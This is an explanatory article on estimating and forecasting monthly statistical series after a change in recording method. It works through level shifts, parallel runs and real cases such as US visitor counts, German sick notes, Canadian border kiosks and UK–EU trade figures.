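# Forecasting a Monthly Series After a Change in How the Data Are Recorded

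## What happens to a monthly series when the way it is recorded changes?

Many public bodies publish monthly counts, such as offences reported to the police, visits to a clinic or travellers crossing a border. Such counts in date order form a monthly time series, which people use to follow events and forecast the next figure. Each count depends on both the events and how they were counted. When an agency moves from paper forms to electronic reporting, or replaces a survey with administrative records (files that an office already keeps to run a service), the counts can jump from one month to the next even if the number of events has not changed.

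Statisticians call such a jump a discontinuity. *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024) defines it as a change in an estimate that results from a new way of collecting the data, rather than from sampling variation or a real development in the series. The cause is a recording change, which is a change in how people count or report events. The underlying quantity is what the series is meant to measure, whatever the method.

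### The parts of a monthly series

Forecasters usually split a series into level, trend, seasonal pattern and noise. The level is the value around which the series moves once the seasonal pattern and noise are removed, and the trend is the level's gradual rise or fall. The seasonal pattern repeats every year. Noise is the unpredictable month-to-month variation, and its standard deviation, σ, measures its usual size.

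Suppose a clinic's level is 1,000 visits a month and January usually runs 10 per cent above it. January's seasonal factor, the usual ratio of that month to the level, is 1.10, so the clinic should expect 1,100 visits. If it gets 1,130, the extra 30 are noise. Dividing 1,130 by 1.10 gives a seasonally adjusted figure of about 1,027, which still contains the noise.

OTexts' *Time series components*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends adding the parts of a series when the seasonal swings stay the same size whatever the level, and multiplying them when the swings grow in proportion to the level. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

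A recording change mostly causes a lasting jump in the level of the series, called a level shift. This is the simplest kind of structural break, which is a sudden change in how a series behaves.

### The published figure and the recording effect

Van den Brakel and Roels, two statisticians at the Dutch national statistics office, write the figure that a survey would give as a true value plus a bias that belongs to the method. The idea, which van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, apply to redesigned surveys, carries over to any count:

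$$y_t = u_t + b_m$$

Here $y_t$ is the published figure for month $t$, $u_t$ is the underlying quantity in that month, and $b_m$ is the effect of the recording method $m$ in use at the time. In a survey, the noise also includes sampling error.

Suppose 1,300 events happen every month. Clerks working from paper forms capture 1,000 of them, so the recording effect of paper is −300. Electronic reporting captures 1,200, so its recording effect is −100. The published figure rises by

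$$b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} = -100 - (-300) = 200$$

and the 1,300 drops out of the sum. A recording change alters $b$ and leaves $u$ alone.

Nobody could work out the 1,300 from the published figures, however. Suppose instead that only 900 events happen each month, and that the paper system counts 100 of them twice and the electronic system 300. The published series is again 1,000 and then 1,200. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, explain that a method's bias is invisible while the method stays the same, and that even after a switch the series can show only the difference between the two methods' biases. A jump in the figures is therefore no reason to think the new method is more or less accurate than the old one.

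For a monthly series, Smith and colleagues put the pieces together as

$$y_t = L_t + S_t + \beta x_t + e_t$$

where $L_t$ is the level including any trend, $S_t$ the seasonal part and $e_t$ the noise. The term $x_t$ is a step variable. It equals 0 before the recording change and 1 from then on, and its coefficient β estimates the shift, 200 in the clerks' case. The old method's bias disappears into the level, since nothing in the data could pull the two apart.

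This simplifies the recording effect by treating it as a fixed number of events. If electronic reporting picks up 20 per cent more than paper did, the jump is 200 when the old system would have shown 1,000, but 240 in a busy month when it would have shown 1,200. Taking logarithms handles that case, because it turns a constant percentage into a constant shift. A new method can also alter the seasonal pattern or the size of the noise, and van den Brakel and Roels allow for both in their models. They advise caution in adjusting for a change in the seasonal pattern, because the added term is flexible enough to absorb real developments, especially when only a few months of data from the new method are available.

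### Which figure the forecaster is after

A forecast of next month's published figure should predict what the agency will record using the method in force that month. If 1,300 events occur each month and the electronic system captures 1,200 of them, the right forecast is 1,200. A forecast of 1,300 would match the actual number of events but exceed the published figure by 100 every month. If the agency went back to paper for the target month, and paper captures 1,000 events, the right forecast would be 1,000.

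Some agencies adjust the figures they publish after a switch, so the forecaster also needs to know which recording system those figures reflect. Van den Brakel and Roels describe two ways of joining the halves of a series, either subtracting the estimated shift from the new months or adding it to the old ones. With the first approach, a count of 1,200 in the electronic system would be published as about 1,000.

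Someone forecasting the published series doesn't need to know the true count, though it matters a great deal to a minister deciding how many clinics to build. News about the underlying quantity is still useful to the forecaster, because if events are about to become 10 per cent more frequent, the electronic figures will probably rise too.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which forecasting begins, and the horizon as how far ahead the forecast extends. If the latest available figure is for April and the forecast is for June, the origin is April and the horizon is two months.

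The error is the forecast minus the outcome. A forecast of 1,150 followed by an outcome of 1,200 has an error of −50. Forecasters can't judge a method well from one error, so they look at the average behaviour of many.

Bias is the average error. A method whose errors are −50, −20, −30 and −20 has a bias of −30, so its forecasts are 30 too low on average. Variance measures how much a method's forecasts would scatter if it were given different stretches of noisy data. If a method is equally likely to forecast 1,160 or 1,240, its average forecast is 1,200 and each forecast is 40 away from that, so the variance is 40², or 1,600.

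The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes one error of 100 count as much as four errors of 50. The square root of the MSFE is in the same units as the series.

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on large pre-trained forecasting models, first splits the outcome into its expected value plus noise ε, and the forecast into the same expected value plus the forecast's own mistake δ. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast leaves an error of δ − ε, whose square is δ² − 2δε + ε². The middle term averages zero because a forecast made only from information available at the origin cannot be correlated with future noise. The average squared error is therefore exactly the average of δ² plus the noise variance σ², so no such forecast can have an average squared error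 below σ².

The average of δ² then splits again, into squared bias plus variance, a standard result that *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) gives for estimators in general. So

$$\text{MSFE} = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

With noise of σ = 60, a bias of −30 and a variance of 1,600, the MSFE is 3,600 + 900 + 1,600 = 6,100, and its square root is about 78. A forecaster who knew the level perfectly would still have a typical error of 60, so a better estimate of the level can reduce the error by at most about 18.

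There is often a tradeoff between bias and variance. Averaging over a long history lowers a forecast's variance, but it introduces bias if part of that history is at a different level, as old-method data are after a recording change.

### Sixty months on paper, four on screen

Suppose an agency counted some kind of event with a paper system for 60 months. The monthly counts averaged 1,000, with noise of σ = 60 and no trend or seasonal pattern. The agency then switched to an electronic system, which recorded 1,150, 1,260, 1,170 and 1,220 in its first four months, an average of 1,200. The forecast origin is month 64, and the agency wants a forecast for month 65, which it will also record electronically.

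The four new figures lie 50 below, 60 above, 30 below and 20 above their own average. Noise with σ = 60 would produce similar scatter, so it is reasonable to assume that σ has not changed. Even the lowest figure is 150 above the old average, or 2.5σ. The estimated shift is 200, but another four months from the same system would have averaged something a little different.

If a forecaster ignores the shift and treats all 64 months as one series, the forecast is their average, 1,012.5. Because 60 of the months come from the old system, the new figures have little effect on this average, and the forecast is nearly 190 below the average of the electronic months.

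The forecaster can also model the shift by keeping all 64 months and adding a step variable, whose coefficient is estimated at 200. The forecast is the old level plus the shift, 1,000 + 200 = 1,200.

The forecaster can instead drop the paper months and forecast from the new level alone. This requires a starting level, which is an estimate of the series' current level. The average of the four electronic months gives 1,200. Using only the latest figure gives 1,220, which forecasters call the naïve forecast.

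Modelling the shift and averaging the new months both give 1,200 here, since the average level before a step has no influence on the forecasts once the model contains that step, as explained in SAS's *Using Predictor Variables*, a page from a statistical software manual. The paper months could still be useful if the series had a seasonal pattern, but four months of data cannot show one.

Ignoring the shift is sometimes the best choice, although it looks foolish when the jump is 200. Boot and Pick (2020) argue in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* that forecasters should ignore small breaks because of the trade-off between bias and variance. If the electronic figures had averaged 1,010, few people would throw away five years of data because of the difference.

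### How a recording change differs from a real shock

The arithmetic above would be the same if, instead of the switch to the electronic system, a new law had raised the number of events by 200 a month. Harvey and Durbin used the step variable in 1986 to estimate the effect of a real change, seat-belt legislation, on British road casualties, and van den Brakel and Roels later applied their method to survey redesigns. A change in recording and a real change differ in what the forecaster knows besides the figures.

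Real shocks tend to arrive without warning. Economists call a sudden change in the average of a series a location shift, and *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) concludes that such shifts cause forecasts to fail badly, whereas a flawed model by itself rarely does. *Seeing into the Future* (Castle and Hendry) gives the example of forecasts of US output around the Great Recession, the deep downturn that began in December 2007. The forecasters had not been told in advance when the downturn would start. Their forecasts were much too high at first and stayed wrong until output had nearly reached its low point, because the models were of a type that keeps returning to the old path.

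A draft of the *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes breaks in official series as usually intentional. It recommends that agencies warn users well in advance, give the timing and reasons, and mark the break clearly in tables and graphs. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) followed this pattern when it promised users of its border survey a single managed set of discontinuities with ample notice (ONS, 2018). The OECD draft adds that advance notice is less dependable for figures drawn from administrative records, because a change in the law or in office procedure can break the series without the statistical agency having any say.

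The cause of a step in the series is usually known as well, but an announced change in recording does not prove that the change caused the step. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* lists changes of method, changes in the wording of questions, errors and real underlying changes as possible reasons for a step, and warns that any single explanation may be spurious. It is also a mistake to assume that every change in recording produces a step, because many changes to questionnaires and registers have no appreciable effect on the figures.

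A recording effect also normally lasts for as long as the agency keeps the method, whereas the effect of a strike or a cold winter fades and that of a recession may deepen before it fades. But a recording effect can change over time. Staff may take months to learn a new system, for example, and van den Brakel and Roels provide a version of their model in which the discontinuity grows over time.

Knowing the date of the switch is not enough to determine the size of the recording effect. Van den Brakel and Roels warn that if the underlying quantity happens to change in the same month, the model's estimate of the recording effect will wrongly include that change. Of the 200 in the example, perhaps 150 came from electronic reporting and 50 from a real rise in events. If both parts persist, the forecast for month 65 is still 1,200. If the real rise was temporary and is already over, the better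 forecast is 1,150, but the forecaster could not have known this from the four electronic figures alone.

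## What have real switches in recording done to the figures?

In the example, the switch to an electronic system raised the count from about 1,000 to about 1,200 in one month and changed nothing else. Few real switches are that simple. Some have moved events from one category to another without changing the total, and others have changed the month in which an event is counted. The US count of overseas visitors is the closest real case to the example.

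### One-night visitors to the United States

On 30 April 2013, US Customs and Border Protection replaced the I-94, a paper card given to foreign visitors, with an electronic record at airports and seaports. Government statisticians use these records to count visitors, whom they define as people who stay at least one night. According to the National Travel and Tourism Office's *International Visitor Arrivals Program*, counting the nights means matching each arrival with a departure. Under the paper system, travellers had to hand in a departure card and airline gate staff had to collect it, and a significant number of cards never came back. Airlines now send lists of departing passengers electronically, so the office can count one-night stays that it used to miss.

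The office adopted the fuller count in January 2014 and released both the old and the new figures for the first four months of that year. Brand USA's *Important Change in 2014 U.S. International Arrivals Reporting*, a notice from the body that promotes US tourism, gives 9,399,652 overseas arrivals on the old basis and 9,874,547 on the new one, a difference of 5.1 per cent. Compared with the same months of 2013, arrivals grew 9.6 per cent using the new figure and 4.3 per cent using the old, so more than half of the apparent growth came from the change in recording. The counts for Canada and Mexico barely changed, since the office takes them largely from those countries' own statistics.

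The I-94 form changed eight months before the published count did. A forecaster who dated the break from news about the form would have started the step variable in May 2013 and mixed eight months of old-method data into the estimate of the new level.

From 2015, a programming error at some airport kiosks caused the electronic records to misclassify foreign visitors as US residents, so the tourism office left them out of its count, as Travel Weekly's *Recount of foreign visitors is good news* reported. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which uses the arrivals to estimate US travel exports, described the number of these travellers as "meaningful and increasing". A growing error produces a widening shortfall instead of a step, and that looks much like a slow loss of visitors. The office stopped publishing the count in April 2018 and resumed in September with revised figures for 2015 to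 2017.

### Sick notes in Germany

The size of the recording effect is much harder to determine in Germany, where health insurers count days of sickness absence from doctors' notes. Patients used to have to send the insurer's copy themselves, but doctors' practices now send it electronically (DAK-Gesundheit, 2025). The insurer BARMER (2026) recorded 17.50 days of absence per person in 2021 and 22.69 in 2022, a rise of 29.6 per cent.

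WIdO (2026), the research institute of the AOK group of insurers, attributes the high level of sick leave since 2022 mainly to electronic sick notes, which capture short illnesses more fully. It extended the trend from 2016 to 2019 and estimated 20.8 days for 2025, 2.5 fewer than the insurers recorded. But that gap includes every departure from the old trend, so more infections after the pandemic would also widen it.

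Grabka and Breer, of the economic research institute DIW Berlin, disagree with WIdO. In *Anstieg der Fehlzeiten im Jahr 2022 liegt nur bedingt an elektronischer Krankschreibung*, they find that absences in a household survey rose by a similar amount, and conclude that the electronic notes explain only part of the rise. This is the stronger evidence, because the survey's figures never depended on whether a note reached an insurer. Zi, a research institute for doctors in the public insurance system, also thinks it likely that more infections and fuller recording both contributed (Zi 2025).

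The date of the switch is also unclear. DAK-Gesundheit says practices were sending notes directly by the start of 2022 at the latest, while DIW Berlin describes a pilot from January 2022 and a nationwide start in January 2023. A phased start would have spread the recording effect over two years.

Whatever caused the rise, most of it has lasted. BARMER still recorded 21.98 days in 2025.

### Disease reports from laboratories

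Doctors and laboratories in the United States must report certain infections to the health authorities, but they often fail to when reports are made on paper. With electronic laboratory reporting, software scans test results and forwards any that match a list of reportable diseases.

Overhage, Grannis and McDonald (2008), in *A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting*, compared electronic and paper reporting in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, over the first three months of 2001. They collected the health department's files, the hospitals' own records of what they had reported, and the output of an electronic network that received results from nine of the county's 13 hospitals. They matched the reports by condition and patient so that each case counted once. Of the resulting 4,785 cases, the electronic system had found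 4,625 and the health department's paper system 944. They report a ratio of 4.4, but these counts give 4.9.

The ratio for all diseases together is a poor guide to any one of them, as these counts from the study show.

| Condition | Paper reports | Electronic reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shigellosis | 27 | 28 | 1.0 |
| Gonorrhoea | 228 | 383 | 1.7 |
| Chlamydia | 398 | 719 | 1.8 |
| Hepatitis C | 164 | 463 | 2.8 |
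| HIV | 23 | 616 | 26.8 |

Someone forecasting shigellosis in Indianapolis could have ignored the new system, but for HIV the old figures would have been useless for predicting the level of the new ones.

Some of the extra reports were not cases. All 22 electronic reports of rubella came from routine screening of pregnant women, whose positive results showed past infection or vaccination, and four reports of Ebola were software errors. Correcting the software can also cause later breaks in the series. Overhage and colleagues mention that the number of cases found rose markedly, long after the original switch, when they noticed another way laboratories recorded a drug-resistant strain of *Staphylococcus*.

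Overhage and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in Hawaii, in which Effler and colleagues compared electronic reports of a limited number of diseases from regional laboratories with conventional reports. The electronic system brought in 2.3 times as many reports and covered an estimated 80 per cent of cases, against 38 per cent for the conventional one. But on almost 30 per cent of the days when the paper system produced a report, nothing arrived electronically, according to M'ikanatha, Southwell and Lautenbach (2003), in *Automated Laboratory Reporting of Infectious Diseases in a Climate of Bioterrorism*. A switch like that can both raise the level of a series and make it noisier.

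Elsewhere the gain was small or absent. Panackal, M'ikanatha, Tsui and colleagues (2002), in *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases*, found 141 reports in one large Pennsylvania health system. They used the overlap between the electronic and paper lists to estimate how many cases both had missed. After they removed false positives, the electronic system covered 74 per cent of cases and paper covered 65 per cent, but with so few reports, the difference could be due to chance.

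In Oklahoma, only two of the 18 laboratories large enough to be required to report electronically were doing so by 2011. Their reports had 90 per cent of the required fields filled in, against 95 per cent for conventional reports from all the other laboratories. These percentages measure how much of each form was filled in, not how many cases were reported, so they are not evidence of whether the count would jump. The missing fields could still matter to a local forecaster, because 97 per cent of them were patients' addresses, and a health department cannot assign a case to a county without knowing where the patient lives.

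*Digitizing death reporting in Zambia* reports that an electronic system recorded an estimated 17.4 per cent of deaths, compared with 11.9 per cent for the manual one. Switching to the electronic system would raise the monthly count by nearly half, though more than four in five deaths would still go unrecorded.

### Reports that arrive sooner

The electronic reports in Indiana also arrived earlier, by an average of 7.9 days among the 818 cases found in both systems. In Pennsylvania, they arrived about four days earlier. The effect on a monthly series depends on how the agency dates its events.

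If each report is counted in the month it arrives, the month of the switch includes its own reports plus about eight days' worth that would otherwise have arrived the next month. With a usual count of 1,000 and a 30-day month, the count would be about 1,260. The following month loses eight days of reports to the month before and gains eight from the month after, so its count returns to 1,000. A forecaster who took 1,260 as the new level would forecast 260 too high.

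If the agency dates events by when they happened, there is no such surge. Counts for the most recent months fill up faster, and later revisions to them are smaller.

### Offices that switch one at a time

Indiana's comparison covers a single quarter, but health departments usually bring laboratories onto an electronic system over several years. Kansas started its system in January 2012. By October 2014, 29 laboratories were reporting electronically and supplied 74 per cent of the state's laboratory reports, according to the *Update on Progress in Electronic Reporting of Laboratory Results*.

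If the new method captures more events than the old one, a rollout of this kind turns the step into a slope. Write $p_t$ for the share of events that the new method covers in month $t$, and β for the full shift. The published level is then

$$L_t = L_{\text{old}} + \beta p_t$$

If the old level is 1,000 and the switch adds 200, a rollout that reaches another quarter of the events each month produces figures of 1,050, 1,100, 1,150 and 1,200. The rise stops when the last office has switched, so a forecaster who extended it as a trend of 50 a month would predict 1,250 for the next month, but the actual figure would be about 1,200. Forecasting from the middle of a rollout is harder still because the final level is unknown, and a later section covers it.

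### Canada's border kiosks

Canada also switched airport by airport, but there the main effect was on the categories. Travellers used to fill in a declaration card during the flight. Ottawa's airport replaced the cards with touch-screen kiosks on 17 March 2017, and Vancouver's followed in April. By September 2018, nine of the 19 airports and terminals that had used the cards had kiosks, but Calgary and Toronto's Terminal 1 did not yet.

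Statistics Canada (2018) judged the counts of overseas visitors comparable before and after the switch from cards to kiosks, except for some small territories and possibly Taiwan. The cards had given accurate totals, even though the agency processed only a sample of them. But it found a small loss of coverage, because perhaps one or two per cent of travellers, such as unaccompanied children, went straight to a border officer and left neither a card nor a kiosk record.

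Several categories within the total were badly distorted:

- Canadians returning from the United States went up, and Canadians returning from other countries went down. Travellers who had flown home from, say, Europe through a US airport should have chosen "Other country via U.S.", but at a kiosk, perhaps with a queue behind them, more of them pressed "U.S. only". The options were also further apart on the screen than on the card.
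- Immigrants went up sharply. On the card, a border officer had marked who was immigrating. At the kiosk travellers chose "immigrate" for themselves, sometimes by mistake, and officers did not correct the entry. Statistics Canada told users not to rely on these figures for kiosk airports.
- Flight crew went up as well. Officers had identified crew by questioning and looking at them, whereas the new system took their names from the airline's list, which may include off-duty staff in ordinary clothes.

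The first distortion mostly moves travellers between categories, since every Canadian who wrongly picks "U.S. only" is counted there instead of in the other category. Someone forecasting all returning Canadians could keep using the same method, but someone forecasting trips to the United States would see a rise that did not come from more travel. Statistics Canada could not determine the size of the errors in travellers' answers, and it advised against comparing 2018 directly with earlier years.

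The categories changed again a few years later. Statistics Canada's *Details on the 2022 redesign of the Frontier Counts program* reports, among other changes, that kiosk travellers who give "work" as their purpose no longer count as visitors, and that overseas residents recorded as staying less than a day no longer count as overnight tourists.

### Irish car sales and the July peak

In 2013 Ireland introduced number plates that show the half of the year in which a car was registered, 131 for January to June and 132 for July to December. Car sales had peaked in January and declined through the rest of the year, but from 2013 they had a second peak in July, which changed the seasonal pattern of Irish retail sales. This was not strictly a recording change, since shops went on reporting their sales as before, but a change in recording can have the same effect.

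Foley reports in *Seasonal Adjustment of the Retail Sales Index*, a note from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, that the adjusted series fell in June, jumped in July and fell again in August in every year from 2015 to 2018. Seasonal adjustment is supposed to remove such repeated movements, but the office's adjustment still partly assumed the old pattern, and car sales weigh heavily in the retail total.

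Foley tested for the break by letting each month's seasonal effect differ before and after January 2013, which takes 11 extra variables, with December as the reference month. The differences were jointly significant, and the office adopted the new model in October 2018, when it had 68 months of data after the break. Foley considers one year of such data the minimum for confirming a seasonal break and three years preferable, so a forecaster may have to work with an unconfirmed break for a year or more.

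### Britain's trade with the European Union

The way UK trade was recorded changed several times within two years, and the official account of those changes also changed. British traders used to report goods traded with the EU in a survey called Intrastat. After the UK left the EU, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, replaced the survey with customs declarations, for exports in January 2021 and for imports in January 2022. Northern Ireland stayed on the survey. Imports switched later because importers of most goods could delay their declarations by up to 175 days during 2021.

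The first import figures on the new basis came out on 11 March 2022. ONS (2022) reported that imports from the EU had risen by £4.7 billion in January, or 24.3 per cent, while imports from the rest of the world were flat. It warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old, but said HMRC was confident that the rise was "predominantly the result of genuine increases in trade". That view had some support, as imports of cars and other transport equipment were recovering from a shortage of computer chips.

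Exports to the EU fell by £3.0 billion in the same month, and about £2 billion of the fall came from a change in when they were recorded (Hughes, 2022, *Understanding the latest changes to UK trade figures with the EU*). When a trader doesn't confirm that goods have left the country, HMRC assumes a departure date. On 21 January it moved that date from five days after the declaration to 15, which shifted ten days of such exports from January to February. February lost ten days to March in turn, so the change lowered only January's total.

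HMRC went on comparing the two methods for imports, and the ONS set out the results in October 2022. The new method recorded about 6 per cent more imports by value than the survey, and about 5 per cent more exports. Most of the difference came from traders that the survey had missed. For imports, traders not registered for VAT, the UK sales tax, accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the value and parcel post for 0.5 per cent. A further 6.9 per cent came from registered traders whose identification numbers did not match any in the survey. HMRC had evidence that around half of these were existing traders with a new number, so it counted about 3.5 per cent as newly captured. The 6 per cent estimate depends heavily on that judgement. The ONS still described its published 2021 figures as its best estimates.

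Three months later, in January 2023, the ONS raised its figure for EU imports in 2021 by 6.6 per cent, or £14.6 billion. For each of 96 product groups, it made a low and a high estimate of what the survey had missed, and used the midpoint unless other evidence, such as EU countries' own export figures, supported the low or high estimate. The increase was 1.8 per cent for fuels and 11.7 per cent for food and live animals, so the overall figure would mislead anyone forecasting either. The ONS applied the same percentage in every month for these groups, but varied the adjustment for parcel post by month, because parcels are seasonal and including them slightly changes the seasonal pattern of the total.

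Then the 2022 figures turned out to be too high, because goods that arrived in late 2021 had been counted in the survey and again in early 2022, when importers sent in their delayed declarations. HMRC and the ONS looked for declarations accepted in 2021 that cleared more than 40 days later, in 2022, and checked with the traders. In October 2023 the ONS took £6.0 billion off imports for January to June 2022 (ONS, 2023). More than two-thirds of this was vehicles, and over half of it came from Germany.

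These corrections allow a rough check on the first official reading. EU imports in December 2021 were about £19.4 billion, and 6.6 per cent of that is £1.3 billion. If the double counting was spread evenly over six months, it added another £1.0 billion to January. Together these amounts make up £2.3 billion of the £4.7 billion rise, or about half, so "predominantly" was too strong. The double counting was also temporary. July 2022 was the first full month without delayed declarations, so forecasts that treated the level of the first half of the year as permanent would have been too high from then on.

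In January 2024 ONS decided not to adjust the figures for years before 2021. It had found no suitable data for that period on parcels or on traders with new identifiers, and it had measured the 5 and 6 per cent gaps only around the time of the switch, in years that the pandemic and Brexit had made unusually volatile. It also advised users not to apply those percentages to the earlier figures. Both the import and export series therefore still have a break in January 2021. The import break had been in January 2022 until ONS raised the 2021 figures.

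### The shapes a break can take

Most of these cases involve more than one kind of break. UK imports had both a lasting step and a six-month bulge, and Canada's categories shifted gradually as airports joined. The table applies each kind of break separately, without noise, to an agency whose count used to average 1,000 a month.

| Shape | What happens to the count | Example, from an old level of 1,000 | Documented case |
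|---|---|---|---|
| Clean step | It jumps in one month and stays there | 1,200, 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 | US overseas arrivals, January 2014, up 5.1 per cent |
| Gradual rise | It climbs as offices join, then levels off | 1,050, 1,100, 1,150, 1,200 | Kansas laboratories joining an electronic system from 2012 |
| Reshuffled categories | The total holds while events move between its parts | 600 + 400 becomes 700 + 300 | Canadians returning by air, from 2017 |
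| Changed seasonality | The yearly average holds while the monthly pattern changes | July 1,110, every other month 990 | Irish retail sales, from 2013 |
| Changed timeliness | One month surges or dips, then the count returns to its old level | 1,260, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | UK exports to the EU, January 2022, about £2 billion too low |

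## How can the recording effect be separated from real change?

In the running example, the monthly count averaged 1,000 on paper and 1,200 in the first four electronic months. Write $\bar y$, $\bar u$ and $\bar e$ for the averages of the published figures, the underlying quantity and the noise. Then

$$\bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{old}} = (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}) + (\bar u_{\text{new}} - \bar u_{\text{old}}) + (\bar e_{\text{new}} - \bar e_{\text{old}})$$

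The brackets on the right are the recording effect, the real change and the noise, in that order. The published figures give only the total, 200, and dividing it into the three parts requires further information. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It exists even when the series does not jump, because a real fall can cancel a recording effect that pushes the figures up.

When an agency changes its method without preparing for the recording effect, that effect can look like real change. The US National Health Interview Survey changed its design in 1997 with no overlap between the old and new versions, and van den Brakel and Roels cite research showing that the new figures made childhood asthma appear less common. In the Netherlands, a redesigned crime survey produced a sharp, unexpected rise in measured offences in 2005, while the interior ministry was running a campaign to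 reduce crime.

### How much of the jump could be noise?

Noise is the easiest of the three to deal with, because its usual size is known. If each month's noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the average of $n$ months has variance σ²/n. The variances of two separate averages add when one is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the estimated shift, meaning its typical error from noise alone, is

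$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{4}} = 60 \times 0.516 \approx 31$$

About two standard errors either side of 200 gives a range of roughly 140 to 260. The estimate was much less certain when the first electronic figures came in.

| Electronic months so far | Their average | Estimated shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 150 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,205 | 205 | 43 |
| 3 | 1,193 | 193 | 35 |
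| 4 | 1,200 | 200 | 31 |

After 12 electronic months, the standard error would be 19. Doubling the paper months from 60 to 120 would hardly help. The standard error would still be above 30, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four electronic months.

The formula assumes that the level was steady on both sides of the switch. If the old level had been drifting, so that only the last four paper months were representative, the standard error would be 60 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 42. Extra months of data also can't separate the recording effect from a real change that happened at the time of the switch. If 50 of the 200 came from a lasting rise in events, more data would make the estimate of 200 more precise, although the recording effect was 150.

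### Running both methods at once

The most reliable way to isolate the recording effect is a parallel run, in which the agency records the same months with both methods. Because the underlying quantity is the same in both sets of figures, subtracting one from the other leaves only the recording effect and some noise.

If the clerks keep filling in paper forms for the same events that the electronic system records, chance variation in the number of events cancels out of the comparison, along with real change. Two separate survey samples have independent noise, which does not cancel. If that noise had a standard deviation of 60 a month in each sample, four months of overlap would give a standard error of 60 × √(2/4), or 42. This is larger than the 31 from the simple before-and-after comparison, but real change can no longer distort the estimate.

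The length of the run depends on the smallest shift that the agency wants to be able to detect. A common standard is a test at the 5 per cent significance level with an 80 per cent chance of finding a shift that exists. To meet it, the shift must be 2.8 times its standard error. With two separate samples and a shift of β, the number of months needed is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

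With σ = 60, a shift of 200 needs two months, a shift of 100 needs six, and a shift of 50 needs 23.

This arithmetic showed that running two surveys in parallel would be very expensive in Australia. The Australian Bureau of Statistics wanted to detect a shift of 2.5 per cent in the number of unemployed people, or about 19,500 people, which is one standard error of the monthly figure. That required a standard error of 2.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.9 per cent. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, the bureau would have had to run both the old and the new survey at full size for 18 months.

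The agency can gain some precision at no extra cost by spreading the same number of new-method interviews over a longer period. It is conducting the old survey anyway, so the longer period adds old-method interviews to the comparison.

The difference between an old and a new survey design can vary widely from month to month, as it did in the Dutch Labour Force Survey, which interviews people five times at three-month intervals. *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* (van den Brakel, 2022) reports a parallel run of the two designs for the first interview from October 2020 to June 2021. The new design gave higher unemployment in all nine months, but the gap ranged from 62,000 to 191,000 people. Each monthly difference had a standard error of about 40,000, while the average difference of 108,000 had a standard error of 15,000.

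Statistics Netherlands had planned to run the two designs together for only three months. When a lockdown stopped interviewers from visiting homes, the agency kept the old design going because a real turning point in the labour market might otherwise have coincided with the switch. The first three months alone would have given a shift of 88,000 with a standard error of about 22,000. The national average also doesn't show how the shift differed between groups. The average shift in unemployment was zero among men aged 25 to 44 and 25,000 among women of the same age.

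A parallel run can still mislead if the two samples differ in something besides the method. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore recommend drawing one sample and assigning people to the old or new method at random. They also warn against improving the new method during the run, because the measured shift would apply to an earlier version that the agency no longer uses.

Before the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) redesigned its main labour force survey in January 1994, it tested the new questionnaire and collection methods on a separate sample about one-fifth the size of the regular one. The test ran from July 1992 to December 1993. Comparison with the regular survey suggested that the new methods would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points. The bureau later added a warning to the article containing its initial estimates of the redesign's effects (BLS, 1994), saying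 that some of them had proved inaccurate. It referred readers to the reassessment by Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*.

Long overlaps have drawbacks besides their cost. Britain was still running its old and new labour force surveys side by side in August 2026, and planned to switch its headline figures in November 2027 if the new survey was ready. ONS acknowledges in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (2026) that running both lowers the quality of each and puts pressure on its other statistics. Users also need to see the results of the overlap. *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from the Office for Statistics Regulation, sets out the regulator's request for a published analysis of how the two surveys' estimates compare.

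### Comparing offices that have switched with those that have not

An agency that cannot run both methods everywhere may be able to switch its offices in stages. The offices still on the old method then show what would have happened without the switch.

Suppose the agency in the running example has two equal groups of offices, each counting 500 events a month on paper. One group switches to the new system and averages 600 over the next four months, while the other stays on paper and averages 525. The new system cannot have caused the rise of 25 in the offices still on paper. If real events rose by the same amount in both groups, the recording effect in the offices that switched is 100 − 25 = 75 events a month. Once every office had switched, the recording effect for the whole agency would be 150, and the other 50 of the total rise of 200 would be real change.

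Allowing for real change in this way makes the estimate less precise. If the noise in the two groups is independent, the estimate of 150 has a standard error of 62, twice that of the simple comparison. Any noise that the groups share, such as the effect of a cold month, cancels out, which makes the estimate more precise.

The method assumes that events would have changed in the same way in both groups. This is doubtful when the busiest or best-equipped offices switch first, because their local conditions may differ from those elsewhere. Choosing at random which units switch first solves this problem. When Australia introduced computer-assisted interviewing into its labour force survey, it first assigned a random 10 per cent of interviewers to the new method, then raised the share to 40 per cent in February 2004, 70 per cent in June and 100 per cent in August. The comparison ends when the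 last unit switches, so a quick rollout leaves little time to collect evidence.

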